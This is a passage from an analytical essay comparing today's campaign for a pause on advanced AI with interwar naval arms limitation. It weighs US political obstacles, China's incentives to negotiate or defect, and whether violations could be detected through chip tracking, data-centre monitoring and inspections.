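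The shipbuilders needed Congress to vote money for every cruiser, so a divided or indifferent Congress meant fewer ships. AI companies can raise their own money, so a divided Congress leaves them free to continue. This makes the AI campaigners' task harder than Detzer's. She could win by persuading a committee to reduce a bill, but supporters of a pause need both houses to pass a bill and a president to sign it.

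Ortutay and Sanders report that heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. According to PauseAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause in principle. These statements could protect politicians who back limits from criticism, but an executive's support may not last. Charles Schwab of Bethlehem Steel approved of naval limits in 1921, and six years later executives of a Bethlehem company helped hire Shearer.

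Some opponents of a pause have no money at stake. In the Quinnipiac poll, 34 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and about half of those in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation. Labow reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. A politician who takes up the cause of restraining AI might therefore gain from it, as Harding gained from naval limitation in 1921.

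### Can the public put pressure on China?

Western campaigners probably can't do much to influence the Chinese government directly. da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia yet, though it is making contacts there. Interwar peace groups had the same difficulty influencing Japan. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October 2026 that President Trump had resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. American campaigners can't easily address that fear by collecting more American signatures.

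China might still want an agreement for reasons of its own. da Rui and Fournes note that a Communist Party plenum called for AI safety oversight in 2024, and that a Chinese safety framework added loss of control to its list of risks in 2025. Ferguson thinks China has a strong reason to negotiate because it is behind the United States. He thinks Chinese leaders may fear that the United States will use its lead to launch a crippling cyberattack, and that they might move against Taiwan first to control its chip factories. He proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop the most dangerous models from spreading, under rules like those against the spread of nuclear weapons.

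Dodge and Hochberg also start from China's weaker position, but conclude that the United States should refuse an agreement. They expect China to sign one, ignore it, and catch up while American companies obey the law. They argue that the United States and its allies should instead develop AI as quickly as possible and deny China the chips and equipment it needs.

The Japanese case partly supports both arguments. Japan signed in 1922 without a mass movement because Admiral Katō Tomosaburō knew it could not outbuild the wealthier United States. This fits Ferguson's claim that the weaker country can have good reasons to accept limits. But a later generation of officers resented the lower ratio and took Japan out of the treaties. A freeze on AI would raise a similar problem, because identical rules for both countries would preserve the American lead.

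Japan's departure from the naval treaties is also a better warning than the one Dodge and Hochberg take from Versailles, because Japan did more damage to naval limitation by leaving openly than by cheating. An AI treaty would need a way to catch violations, but it would also need to give China a reason to stay in.

### Could anyone see a violation?

Miotti thinks countries could check compliance because advanced AI needs an enormous, visible industry. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and one in the Netherlands makes the machines used to produce them. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images.

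Dodge and Hochberg reply that inspectors cannot see what a data centre is used for. The same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack, without any change they could count. They also point out that people already evade controls on chips. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use such chips through cloud services.

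But Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on some of the same controls a treaty would need. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them from China, it could use much of that knowledge to check compliance with a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that export controls slow China down even when some chips get through, whereas a treaty that one country evaded would slow only the country that obeyed it. So they disagree with Miotti mainly about how much cheating there could be before an agreement stopped working.

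The naval treaties survived some cheating. Foreign governments could count Japan's cruisers but only suspected that the *Mogami* class was over the tonnage limit. Data centres are similar, because a satellite can show the building but not what the computers inside are doing. The extra 1,200 tons made each cruiser somewhat better, but a secret training run could matter much more if it produced a system far ahead of everyone else's.

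Scher and colleagues would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them, which is much more intrusive than anything in the naval treaties. France wanted international supervision of disarmament in 1927, but Britain and the United States refused. An AI agreement would require the American and Chinese governments to accept inspection of some of their most valuable secrets. They may also have limited time to arrange inspections. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to make monitoring harder, and thinks it could become impossible within a few years.
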